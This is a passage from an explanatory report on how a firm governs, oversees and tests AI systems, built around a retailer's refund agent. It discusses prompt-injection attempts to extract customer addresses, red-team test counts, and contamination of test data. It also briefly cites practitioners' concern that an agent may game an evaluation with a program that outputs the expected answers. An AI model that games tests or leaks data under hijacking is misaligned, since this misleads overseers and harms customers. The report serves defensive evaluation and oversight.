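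The refund agent is in the high tier mainly because it can read addresses. If IT hid the addresses and capped each refund at £100, the agent would drop to the middle tier without any change to its model or job. Changing permissions is often a cheaper way to lower a risk than improving a model.

Banks rank their models in a similar way. The Federal Reserve bases a model's *materiality* on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output affects the bank's decisions. But the Federal Reserve defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. A retailer that copied this definition might put applicant ranking in a low tier because a few poor hires cost it little, and overlook the people it turned away.

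A low-tier use still needs an entry and a note of what would move it to a higher tier. The product-description tool, for example, would move up if the retailer began selling food and used the tool to write the allergy warnings.

### Who may approve, refuse, widen and stop

If the head of customer service proposes a high-tier use, she and a reviewer from outside her department must both sign before it starts, and either can refuse. Adding a permission, a purpose or a group of customers later should need the same two signatures. Letting the refund agent change delivery addresses, for example, could create more risk than launching it did.

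One person should be able to stop the agent alone, even if that person is the supervisor on a Saturday shift. If she stops it by mistake, the retailer loses about £2,600 a day in savings (1,300 × £2) and has a queue of annoyed customers. If she has to find a second signatory first, the agent may go on giving out addresses until Monday. Restarting it can wait for the owner and the reviewer.

These rights are easier to enforce if the firm builds them into its software. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a global bank whose committee set a risk tier, compulsory controls and decision rights for each approved use of AI. The bank then encoded these in its credit-approval system, so managers dealing with borrowers couldn't skip a validation step. Exceptions needed sign-off from both the business and the risk department. The retailer's IT team could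 likewise refuse to give an agent any new permission until the request carried both signatures.

Someone also has to be responsible for each step that follows an AI system's output. At another global bank, Lanzolla and colleagues found that a fraud-detection system worked well technically, but alerts went to the wrong team or stayed unresolved because no group was clearly responsible for the next step. The bank mapped the process and gave fraud analysts clearer authority to close weak alerts. Customer-service staff contacted clients only after the fraud team had reviewed the case.

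The owner and the reviewer may disagree about how much risk is acceptable or what counts as good evidence. Each should write down which test result would change their mind. If that doesn't settle the disagreement, a named executive decides within, say, five working days and records the reasons. The executive's bonus shouldn't depend on how many conversations the agent handles. Until then, the agent keeps its narrower permissions, or stays off if the dispute is about restarting it.

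### A committee, the business unit or independent review

Many firms could give all these decisions to a central committee. Its members would see every request, apply the same standard to each, and notice when departments bought similar tools. But a committee that reviews four uses a month needs 15 months to review 60, and departments may stop asking for approval. If the committee approves something harmful, its members can also blame one another.

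Leaving the decisions to each business unit is faster, and its staff know the work best. The head of customer service, for example, knows which complaints are difficult. But she also has to show the board that the AI agent is handling more conversations, so she would benefit from accepting the risks she is supposed to judge.

Banks divide responsibility for a model among three groups. The people who build or use the model run it, independent validators test it, and internal auditors check whether everyone, including the validators, followed the bank's policies. The Federal Reserve calls the reviewers' work *effective challenge*, which requires the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to get something changed. At a bank that Lanzolla and colleagues studied, the team behind a model for raising credit limits documented the model's data, decision thresholds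 and bias tests. An independent model-risk unit reviewed the documents, and internal audit verified that the team had followed the steps.

A retailer probably can't pay for three separate teams, but the Federal Reserve's guidance puts the rigour of the validation above the structure of the department that does it. The important thing is that the owner doesn't review her own work, and a smaller firm can still ensure that. A finance manager with some training could review the refund agent, and an outside auditor could check a sample of decisions once a year.

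A mixture of structures seems best for most firms, although there is little evidence on which structure prevents more failures. Business units can approve low-tier uses themselves, as long as they list them. Middle-tier uses also need an independent reviewer, and a small committee can focus on high-tier uses and those that cross departments.

### Matching controls to the system

Lanzolla and colleagues propose choosing controls according to whether a system learns while in use and how widely its decisions spread.

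| | Effects stay within one function | Effects spread across functions or firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system stays fixed in use | Rules-based controls | Rules-based and propagation-risk controls |
| The system learns in use | Rules-based controls and ex-post alignment | All three |

Rules-based controls are limits and tests that a firm sets in advance, such as the score at which a lender raises a credit limit. Ex-post alignment means judging outcomes after the system has produced them. Microsoft, for example, has evaluators compare outputs with expert-written policies on what is fair or acceptable, and independent reviewers confirm where the system falls short. Propagation-risk controls deal with failures that spread between connected systems. The European Central Bank's cyber stress tests map how financial institutions depend on one another, then simulate how a local disruption could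 spread between them.

The scheme sensibly avoids giving every system the same checks, but it is a poor fit for agents built on fixed models. Lanzolla and colleagues class many generative models, which produce text or images, as static because developers train them beforehand and they don't update during use. They also list customer-service chatbots among the systems that suit rules-based controls. The refund agent would therefore fall in the top-left cell, which has the lightest controls.

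Rules-based controls work when staff can write down how a system should decide, and nobody can do this fully for a language model. Lanzolla and colleagues partly recognise this problem. They recommend ex-post alignment for systems whose logic is opaque, and note that generative AI can answer the same prompt differently each time. But a model can be opaque without learning in use, so distinguishing fixed from learning systems doesn't identify which systems need their outcomes checked.

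An agent's behaviour can also change while its model stays fixed. Staff may edit its instructions, or the agent may save notes on one conversation and read them in the next. If the refund agent saves a note that a customer "doesn't need a courier check", it may skip the check every time that customer writes.

Asking how widely effects spread is more useful for agents. Lanzolla and colleagues single out agents as a source of propagation risk because agents start actions and work with other systems. The retailer could easily get the answer wrong, though, because its agent seems to affect only customer service, and staff may not know that the warehouse relies on the refund log.

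For an agent, two questions should probably replace the first distinction: whether staff can state in advance what a correct output is, and whether the agent's behaviour can change without anyone's approval. The retailer can state a maximum refund but not every fair reply, and its agent can change without approval. The retailer therefore needs a refund cap, regular checks on a sample of conversations, and a rule that the warehouse is told before the log changes.

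The scheme draws on interviews at seven organisations, mostly in finance, and on documents from more than 40 other financial institutions. These sources are good evidence of how such firms organise their controls, but the researchers didn't measure whether firms that follow the scheme have fewer failures.

### What NIST and ISO ask for

Two general frameworks cover much of this procedure, and both are voluntary. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published as version 1.0 in 2023, groups the work into four functions. *Govern* includes keeping an inventory, assigning roles and making executives responsible. *Map* covers a system's purpose and the people it affects, *measure* covers testing and tracking, and *manage* covers setting priorities and responding, including being able to deactivate a system. The framework doesn't set how much risk a firm should accept, so the retailer would still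 have to decide whether its agent may see addresses. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page states that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in April 2026 the agency released a concept note for a companion profile aimed at critical infrastructure operators.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. A firm that follows it has to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls and justify the ones it leaves out. It must also carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. An outside body can then certify the firm. The certificate covers the firm's management process and doesn't certify that any particular system works well. The firm defines the certificate's scope, so buyers should check whether it includes the system they are buying.

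### What the EU requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act is binding, and it applies to firms outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, so a British retailer with customers in Ireland can't ignore it. The Act divides most duties between deployers and *providers*. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The retailer may well be both, because it built its agent around a rented model and runs it under its own brand.

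The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Since February 2025 the Act had required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of *AI literacy*, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. They must now "take measures to support the development" of literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The lawmakers said the stricter duty didn't suit every firm and burdened smaller ones in particular.

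The duty is weaker but still binding. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes it as an "obligation of means", so a firm must make an effort but need not achieve a set result. The retailer could meet it by training customer-service staff to recognise the agent's common mistakes. A general lecture on AI would help them less, and the Act requires firms to consider the context in which staff use a system.

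Heavier duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These include systems for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The list covers ranking job applicants but not handling refunds. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed the duties for the listed purposes from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

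From the relevant date, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. As far as it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the provider and authorities. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Firms that use a listed system to make or support decisions about people must tell those people too. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before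 first use.

If the retailer's personnel department turns a general-purpose system into a tool for ranking applicants, the retailer can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's much longer list of duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, contains this rule. The original provider would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. These legal consequences are reason enough to record each system's purpose in the inventory.

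The postponement also gives firms a reason to deploy early. The high-risk duties will cover a system in service before the start date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer that starts ranking applicants with AI in November 2027 could avoid duties that would bind a rival that starts in January 2028. The retailer will need a record of when each use began and what changed later to know whether the duties apply. It may also have to decide whether replacing the model counts as a significant change. Official guidance on which systems count as high-risk was still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

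### What bank regulators ask for

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, sets out principles for managing models in a 2023 statement called SS1/23. Banks should identify and classify their models, make the board and senior managers responsible for them, develop them carefully, validate them independently, and limit the damage where a model is weak. The principles are technology-neutral, so a language model isn't exempt just because it is new.

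In October 2025 the PRA met 21 firms and asked whether frameworks built on SS1/23 could deal with the risks of AI, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). Breeden and Woods report in *Letter from Sarah Breeden Sam Woods to Chancellor* that most participants at separate meetings saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI. They did support changing risk management as banks deploy more complex AI. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the PRA planned refinements during 2026. Lagan explains in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* that, under a narrower change in April, banks that use their own models to calculate capital must now assess their stress-testing models against SS1/23 as well.

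On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. The new text is aimed mostly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The regulators' guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, announced a plan to request information about banks' use of both. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that the omission leaves bankers to work out how to handle agents themselves. The complaint is fair, since banks most need help with agents. But a bank can still apply the guidance's general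 principles to an agent, and the regulators expect its existing risk management to guide the controls it chooses.

Under one of those principles, the Federal Reserve generally expects a bank to validate a model before first using it, but accepts that a business need may occasionally be too urgent to wait. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected by them, and restrict the model or monitor it more closely. The retailer could write the same exception into its own approval rules. The exception would need an expiry date, because otherwise an agent approved in a hurry before Christmas might still be running unvalidated in June.

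## Learning about a system the firm did not build

The finance manager who reviews the refund agent can read the instructions the retailer's staff wrote and check the permissions they set. She can't inspect the model's training or the numbers inside the model, because the developer keeps both to itself. The retailer has to learn about the model from the developer's documents, outside testers, and its own trials and use of the system. How much it learns depends on what its staff already know.

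### Why learning takes prior knowledge

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Their argument rests partly on the idea from psychology that people remember new facts by linking them to ideas they already have. In one experiment they cite, students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal.

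Suppose the developer announces that its new model follows instructions more strictly. The employee who wrote the agent's instructions remembers a clumsy line, "always apologise and offer a refund", which the old model mostly ignored, and realises that it could now cost the firm money. A colleague who has never seen the instructions reads the same announcement and does not notice the risk.

A firm can assign one person to follow technical news and explain it to everyone else. Cohen and Levinthal call this person a *gatekeeper*, and warn that the gatekeeper's colleagues still need enough background to understand what they hear. They think a firm does better to put many of its people in touch with the outside world when a technology changes quickly and nobody can tell who will need new information.

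Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm that doesn't invest in a field early may find it hard to build expertise there later. A retailer that leaves everything about AI to its supplier saves on training, but after a few years it may have nobody who can judge the supplier's advice. Their argument was about innovation, so applying it to oversight is an extension, though a fairly natural one.

The theory assumes that only people learn, and Pedota argues in *Minds and machines* (2026) that AI has made this assumption outdated. He conducted 40 interviews with technical and business experts at eight small and medium-sized Italian firms that both use and sell AI. He concludes that a firm's accumulated data now forms part of what it knows, because AI can find patterns in the data that nobody thought to look for. He also describes *cognitive duality*, a firm's ability to combine knowledge of the work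 with knowledge of AI. People who know the work notice odd outputs, and AI specialists know what they can change. In his interviews, this ability depended on frequent contact between the two groups.

Much of Pedota's account concerns models that learn from a firm's own data. The retailer's rented model doesn't learn from old refund records unless someone trains it on them, so more data won't automatically improve the agent. The records are still useful as test cases. Cognitive duality applies more directly, because the retailer needs people who understand refunds and people who understand language models, and it probably has few who understand both.

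### The developer's system card

A *system card* is a document that describes a model, the tests the developer ran before release, and the results. It is usually the most detailed account of the model available to a deployer. Suppose the card for the retailer's model contains the following results, which are invented but of a common kind.

| Result in the card | What the retailer learns | What it still doesn't know |
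| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% of answers to general-knowledge questions are wrong, down from 5% | The model is probably more accurate than the previous one | How often the agent misquotes the returns policy |
| The model resists 98% of attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in a message | A persistent attacker will probably succeed | Whether that attacker could obtain a customer's address |
| The model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons | Very little about refunds | Whether the agent will also refuse to help someone return a kitchen knife |

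The hijacking result is the most useful to the retailer. If the model resists 98% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The retailer can conclude, before running its own tests, that it shouldn't rely on the model to protect addresses, which is one more reason to hide them from the agent.

The developer can't answer the questions in the last column because it has never seen the retailer's instructions, returns policy or order system. It also chose the tests and sells the model, and it usually writes the card at release, before customers have learned much about the model. The reviewer should check that the card covers the version the retailer rents, then send the developer a short list of questions about what is missing.

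### What a contract can add

A contract can require a supplier to provide information it might otherwise withhold. The retailer could ask for the exact version of the model, advance notice of any change, and a period in which both the old and new versions are available. It could also ask the supplier to report serious failures other customers have had with the same model. If the retailer buys its agent from a firm that rents the model from someone else, the contract should require that firm to pass on the developer's notices.

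A small customer usually has to accept standard terms, but it can choose products whose terms suit it. OpenAI promises in its developer documentation to email affected customers when it plans to retire a model. It lists each model as active, deprecated (still usable, but with a retirement announced) or shut down. An unofficial guide, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, gives the minimum notice as three months for some specialised models and as little as two weeks for previews, with less if safety requires it. If the retailer needs six weeks to retest its agent, it shouldn't build the agent on a preview.

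Even a long notice period is useless if the notice goes to an engineer who has left the company, so the retailer should give the supplier a shared email address and assign someone to read what arrives. A contract also can't produce knowledge that the supplier lacks. A clause that promises compensation for leaked addresses may help the retailer recover some money, but it doesn't show how likely a leak is.

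### Outside tests and the firm's own trials

Independent evaluators don't profit from selling the model, and they can run the same test on several developers' models. The retailer can use their results to decide which models to try. But evaluators normally test a model with their own instructions and tools, and a model that ranks first at writing software may be mediocre at applying a returns policy.

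Public test questions can also leak into a model's training data, and the model then scores well partly because it was trained on the answers. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in industries from banking to defence in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). One, at a software-services firm, called evaluation essential but said such contamination undermined it. Another said evaluators must check whether an agent is cheating, for instance with a program it wrote to output the expected answers without solving the problem.

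The retailer's own trials avoid some of these problems, because its staff can test the whole system on cases that no developer has seen. They could take 200 old complaints, let the agent decide each one without paying out any money, and compare its decisions with the clerks' original ones.

Staff and customers who deal with a system over time learn things that a trial misses. A development lead at a company that makes software for scheduling airline crews told Bosch and colleagues that about 10,000 crew members look at its schedules and wonder "why didn't I get that". People with that much at stake will spot many mistakes. But staff don't learn of mistakes that nobody reports, such as when the refund agent wrongly turns down a customer who then gives up.

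### Five AI tools in a hospital

Comparing the agent with past decisions assumes that those decisions were right, and that the records contain what the clerks knew when they made them. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) follows doctors who ran into both problems. For 11 months in 2019, the researchers observed the radiology department of a major US hospital as it considered five AI tools for reading medical images. They sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews. The 23 managers in the study were mostly practising radiologists who also had a say in which tools the department adopted.

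Managers first looked at each tool's *AUC*, a standard measure of accuracy, and the reported values were excellent. For a tool that separates diseased from healthy cases, the AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The reported AUC was 0.989 for a tool that judged children's bone age from hand X-rays and 0.93 for one that looked for cancer in mammograms, which was 0.11 higher than the AUC of the radiologists in the comparison.

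The hospital then tried all five tools on its own images, and each performed worse than expected. The tool for outlining brain tumours marked part of a patient's scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

The managers looked for the reason and came to question the *ground truth*, the answers that developers treat as correct when they train and test a tool. An AUC measures how well a tool's outputs match those answers, so if experts supplied wrong answers, a tool could get a perfect score by repeating them. Radiologists often disagree about the same image, and one radiologist may read it differently on another day. The field had several standards for brain tumours, which gave different outlines.

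The answers also left out most of how radiologists work. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish *know-what*, the conclusions an expert can write down, from *know-how*, the practised skill that produces them. A radiologist reading a mammogram compares it with the patient's earlier images, and the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. In the mammogram tool's study, radiologists saw only the current image because the developers wanted to compare them with the tool like for like. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and did not use clinical information that doctors considered very important.

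The hospital's own trials had a similar weakness. The mammogram tool's developers had used biopsy results as ground truth, and the ultrasound tool's developers had used laboratory results or a diagnosis after a year. For most cases in its trials of these tools, the hospital used one radiologist's judgement, which is arguably a worse standard. When a tool and the radiologist disagreed, nobody could be sure which was wrong. One manager said that in the mammogram trial, both had been wrong in many cases.

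The future of those two tools was still unclear at the end of the study, while the other three moved towards further use. Managers accepted a flawed tool for measuring brain tumours because they thought their existing method was terrible. They accepted mistakes from a chest X-ray tool because it only moved urgent cases up the queue, and a radiologist would still read every image.

The study covered one department and tools that classified images rather than writing replies or taking actions, so it can't show how often AI tools disappoint in general. But its point about ground truth should apply wherever a firm tests AI against expert judgement. In a later article for managers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, the same researchers advise buyers to ask vendors how they chose their ground truth, and to treat reluctance to discuss it as a serious warning sign.

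### Who should take part in an evaluation

Suppose a clerk at the retailer refused a refund for a missing parcel last year. The record contains the refusal and the courier's proof of delivery, but not her call to the courier, who remembered handing the parcel to the customer. A tester with only the record may conclude that proof of delivery is enough to refuse a refund, and mark the agent wrong whenever it refunds a customer whose parcel went to the wrong house.

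The people who do the work therefore have to help decide what counts as a correct answer. The retailer could ask two experienced clerks to judge the same 100 complaints separately, using all the information they normally would. If they agree on 85, an agent that matches one clerk's judgment 85% of the time agrees with her about as often as her colleague does. The clerks may have disagreed on the other 15 because the returns policy is unclear, which the retailer should fix before it blames the agent. The clerks also need to review the agent's errors one by one, because its mistakes might be much more expensive than a clerk's even if the agreement rate is the same.

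Someone who understands the software should sit with the clerks, because the clerks may not be able to tell whether a bad reply came from the model, the instructions or an outdated order record. In *Organizational Capabilities for AI Implementation*, Weber, Engert and colleagues (2022) similarly found, from 25 interviews with practitioners, consultants and academics, that developing a system jointly helps the people involved cope with how hard AI is to understand.

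The person who wrote the agent's instructions shouldn't write all the tests. She will test the situations she thought of, which the agent probably handles well. A telecoms architect in the study by Bosch and colleagues made the same point about AI that writes both a program and its tests: "you test what you implemented and not what you should".

Clerks may have good reason not to share what they know. Lebovitz and colleagues describe another study in which salespeople kept working their own way and used a new AI tool only for show. The data they produced helped train the tool and make it look legitimate, and the company eventually laid off the whole sales staff. The retailer can't expect clerks to be candid if they think they are training their replacement, so it should tell them what will happen to their jobs before it asks for their help.

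### When the supplier retires the model

OpenAI plans to shut down the original August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. It recommends GPT-5.5 as the replacement, according to a table in *Clarification needed*, a thread on its developer forum. If the refund agent had run on the original version for all 16 months, the staff would know what triggers even its rarer faults and would have added instructions to prevent them. After the switch, they would have to test for those faults again and check whether the added instructions cause new ones.

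The retailer may not notice the switch. Developers often offer a model under both a dated name, which always refers to the same version, and an undated name, which they can redirect to a newer one. In the forum thread, a customer asks which model the undated name for a smaller GPT-5 model will refer to after the dated version closes, and whether it is safe to move to the undated name. If the retailer uses a dated name and forgets the deadline, the agent stops working that day and the failure is obvious. With an undated name, the agent may keep running on a model that nobody at the retailer has tested.

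How much warning a firm gets before a model is withdrawn can depend on how it uses the model. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app on 13 February, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026). OpenAI said only 0.1% of daily users still relied on the model. Business customers who had built their own assistants inside ChatGPT had about nine weeks' notice, because they could keep using GPT-4o in them until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Firms whose software connected directly to the model could keep using it after that date.

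Suppliers also withdraw the tools that firms use with a model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company announced on 3 June 2026 that it would close Agent Builder, its product for assembling agents, on 30 November. Firms that used Agent Builder had almost six months to rebuild their agents elsewhere.

Even a few months can leave little time for retesting. If 12 of the retailer's 60 AI uses depend on one model, and one employee needs three working days to retest each, the work takes 36 working days, or just over seven weeks. She should start with the high-tier uses and run the old and new models on the same conversations while both are available. She can find the affected uses in the inventory, but she also needs the old test cases and a note of why staff added each odd line to the instructions. If those exist only in a colleague's memory, the retailer can lose them if that colleague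 resigns.

### When people leave or stop practising

Staff who stay can also lose the ability to check an AI system, because skills fade without use. A clerk who once settled 40 complaints a day knew from experience which stories about missing parcels were suspicious. After a year of approving the agent's decisions, she may find it much harder to tell when one is wrong, and a clerk who joined after the agent was introduced may never have learned how.

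An engineering lead at a retail bank told Bosch and colleagues that employees who hand their core thinking to AI lose the ability to do it themselves and can no longer judge the AI's output critically. Another practitioner, in financial analytics, said that senior engineers become much more productive with AI, while juniors become less effective because they don't understand the system well enough to check the results. If firms then sideline their juniors, they may run short of senior engineers later. Someone in government IT complained that junior developers were accepting shallow solutions and bloated code.

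The researchers used these interviews to build a "health check" that describes a firm on eight dimensions, each with five levels. One dimension is whether the firm sustains its workforce's capability. Most interviewees described firms at the bottom two levels, where expertise is eroding or nobody manages the effect of AI on skills. A few described firms at the third level, which track those effects and offer some training, and none put their firm higher. Bosch and colleagues say that higher levels aren't inherently better, since a firm with modest uses of AI may not need elaborate controls. That is sensible for most dimensions, but it is hard to see when a firm should let expertise erode.

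The interviewees were senior people, speaking partly about their juniors, and nobody measured anyone's skills. Experienced engineers have probably always complained about beginners' code. The interviews are better evidence that firms are worried and mostly aren't managing the problem than of how quickly skills decline.

Some of Pedota's interviewees were more hopeful, saying that AI can capture what an experienced employee knows but can't easily put into words, so that the knowledge stays when she leaves. This may work for a while, but Pedota warns that models get worse as conditions move away from those they were trained on, and that people who know the work have to notice. If the retailer's courier starts leaving parcels in lockers, a model that captured last year's judgement won't account for the excuses that have become plausible.

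Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people and AI tools could work in parallel, so that both keep learning and the firm can compare them, though they consider this difficult and expensive. The retailer could do this on a small scale by having its clerks settle 20 missing-parcel claims a week without seeing the agent's answers. At ten minutes each, the claims would take three hours and 20 minutes a week. The clerks would stay in practice, and the retailer would gain about 1,000 test cases a year.

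## Testing a system before release

Suppose the developer of the retailer's model gives six weeks' notice that it will replace the model. Before switching, the retailer has to find out whether the refund agent works as well on the new one. The clerks' past decisions supply some test cases, but the head of customer service and her reviewer also have to agree on what counts as a failure, how to score each reply and what result is good enough.

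### Naming the failures

They should start with the failures that would harm customers or the retailer. The agent might give a refund that the returns policy doesn't allow, refuse one that it does allow, promise something the retailer doesn't offer, or send a customer's details to somebody else. Each failure has to be defined precisely enough that two clerks reading the same conversation would usually agree on whether it happened, so "the agent handles refunds badly" is too vague.

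The definition of failure can change a test's result a lot. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a narrow definition, which covers only harmful replies, with wider ones that add first failures to refuse and then gibberish. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish in 6.10% of its replies. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but failed to refuse in 14.14%. At 40,000 conversations a month, counting gibberish could add about 2,400 failures a month for a model like GPT-OSS.

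*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes that each use of AI should have a *failure budget*, a limit on failures per 1,000 requests, weighted by severity. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. Separate budgets make sense, since a lender's credit decisions and its internal search tool shouldn't have to meet the same standard. But under these weights, six low-severity failures, such as clumsy replies, use up as much of the budget as one critical failure, such as a leaked address. A firm would do better to set a separate limit for each type of serious failure.

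### Drawing ordinary cases

To estimate how often the agent will fail in real use, the retailer needs realistic test cases. It can draw 600 conversations at random from the past three months of logs, including routine ones. If staff choose cases by hand, they will tend to pick the conversations they remember, which are probably the unusual ones.

The cases also have to be independent. Running 60 conversations ten times each gives 600 results but only 60 cases. The repeats measure how much the agent's answer varies when a customer sends the same message, but not how the agent handles kinds of complaint missing from the 60. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds this problem in developers' published safety results. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as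 solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A reader can't treat such attempts as independent cases, or interpret a reported 0% without knowing how many cases the developer ran.

Even a large random sample may mislead if the agent has learned the test conversations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists as a separate condition that good results must carry over to situations outside the test. The retailer should therefore keep its test conversations out of the agent's instructions, where staff often put examples of good replies.

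### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the new version of the agent makes no serious error in 600 representative, independent cases. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.5%. So with 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than about 0.5%. This is the 3/*n* rule again, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Surgeons use it when an operation has not yet gone badly wrong, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients.

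| Cases without a serious error | Upper limit on the true error rate | Serious errors this would allow in 40,000 conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 1,200 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 4 |

The true number of errors may be much lower than the limit, or zero. But the retailer would need about 30,000 clean cases, not 600, to claim a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the 600 cases include one serious error, the upper limit rises to about 0.8%, or 316 errors a month.

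Kaur, who works at a security firm, shows that a perfect test score quickly becomes less informative as failures become rarer. With 520 test prompts, a system that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of a perfect score, and one that fails half as often has a 77% chance. A perfect score is therefore only weak evidence that a system is the safer of the two. But a system that fails once in 100 requests has less than a 1% chance of a perfect score. Kaur concludes that tests of ordinary size can rule out common failures but not rare, catastrophic ones.

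### Adding hard cases separately

Strangers rarely contact the refund agent posing as customers. If this happens in one conversation in 2,000, a random sample of 600 will probably contain no examples, so finding no failures in the sample will be almost no evidence that the agent protects addresses.

The retailer can instead write 300 varied attempts to make the agent leak. If none succeeds, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is 1% per attempt. Customers make about 20 such attempts each month, so the retailer could expect at most 0.2 leaks a month, or two or three a year. Supporting the same claim with ordinary conversations would take 600,000 of them without a leak. The calculation assumes that the guess of one attempt per 2,000 conversations is right and that real thieves are no cleverer than the retailer's testers.

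Staff should report the two sets of results separately. Combining the 300 attempts with the 600 ordinary conversations would give the failure rate for a shop where a third of the customers try to steal.

Hard cases also include those near a boundary. Lanzolla and colleagues mention a bank whose early model for raising credit limits sometimes changed its decision unexpectedly after a small change in the inputs. If the retailer's policy allows returns within 30 days, it can check whether the agent handles returns on day 30 and day 31 correctly.

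One attempt by a skilled attacker can sometimes provide more evidence than thousands of ordinary prompts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a tester can break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the tester tries and fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. Using ordinary prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much. But a tester who breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often provides no evidence, so a high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test.

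### A bank's comparison of 100 files

One bank that Lanzolla and colleagues studied tested each new model for lending to mid-sized companies on the files of 100 existing clients. Relationship managers, who deal with those clients, compared the model's recommendations with their own assessments. When the two differed, the team responsible for the model investigated whether the difference came from something the managers had missed or just from a quirk in the data. The bank approved the model only after the recommendations matched the assessments closely enough and the bank understood why they had differed.

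Lanzolla and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 files the model and the managers disagreed on. If there had been none, the true rate of disagreement could still have been 3%. If there had been eight, it could plausibly have been anywhere from about 4% to 15%. A random sample of 100 files would almost certainly include a fault that affects one file in 20, but would have less than a 10% chance of including one that affects one file in 1,000.

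The bank could still learn a lot about common mistakes from the test. If five of the eight disagreements involved seasonal businesses, for example, the bank could test another 50 files from such businesses. It might also learn that its managers disagree with one another.

The test also shows little about how the model would assess applicants the bank would normally refuse, because all the files came from clients it had already accepted. The managers should write down their own decisions before they see the model's, because seeing the model's first may make them more likely to agree with it.

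### When the grader makes mistakes

A clerk who spends three minutes on each conversation can read 600 in 30 hours, but would need 1,500 hours to read 30,000. Firms therefore often use another language model to grade the replies. That model also makes mistakes, which can badly distort the measured error rate when the true rate is low.

Suppose the new version of the agent writes 10,000 test replies and 1% of them are bad. The grader flags 90% of the bad replies but wrongly flags 2% of the good ones.

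| | Grader flags the reply | Grader passes the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 bad replies | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 good replies | 198 | 9,702 |

The grader flags 288 replies, so the error rate appears to be 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. Most of the flags are false alarms because good replies far outnumber bad ones.

A firm that knows how often its grader errs can correct the estimate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

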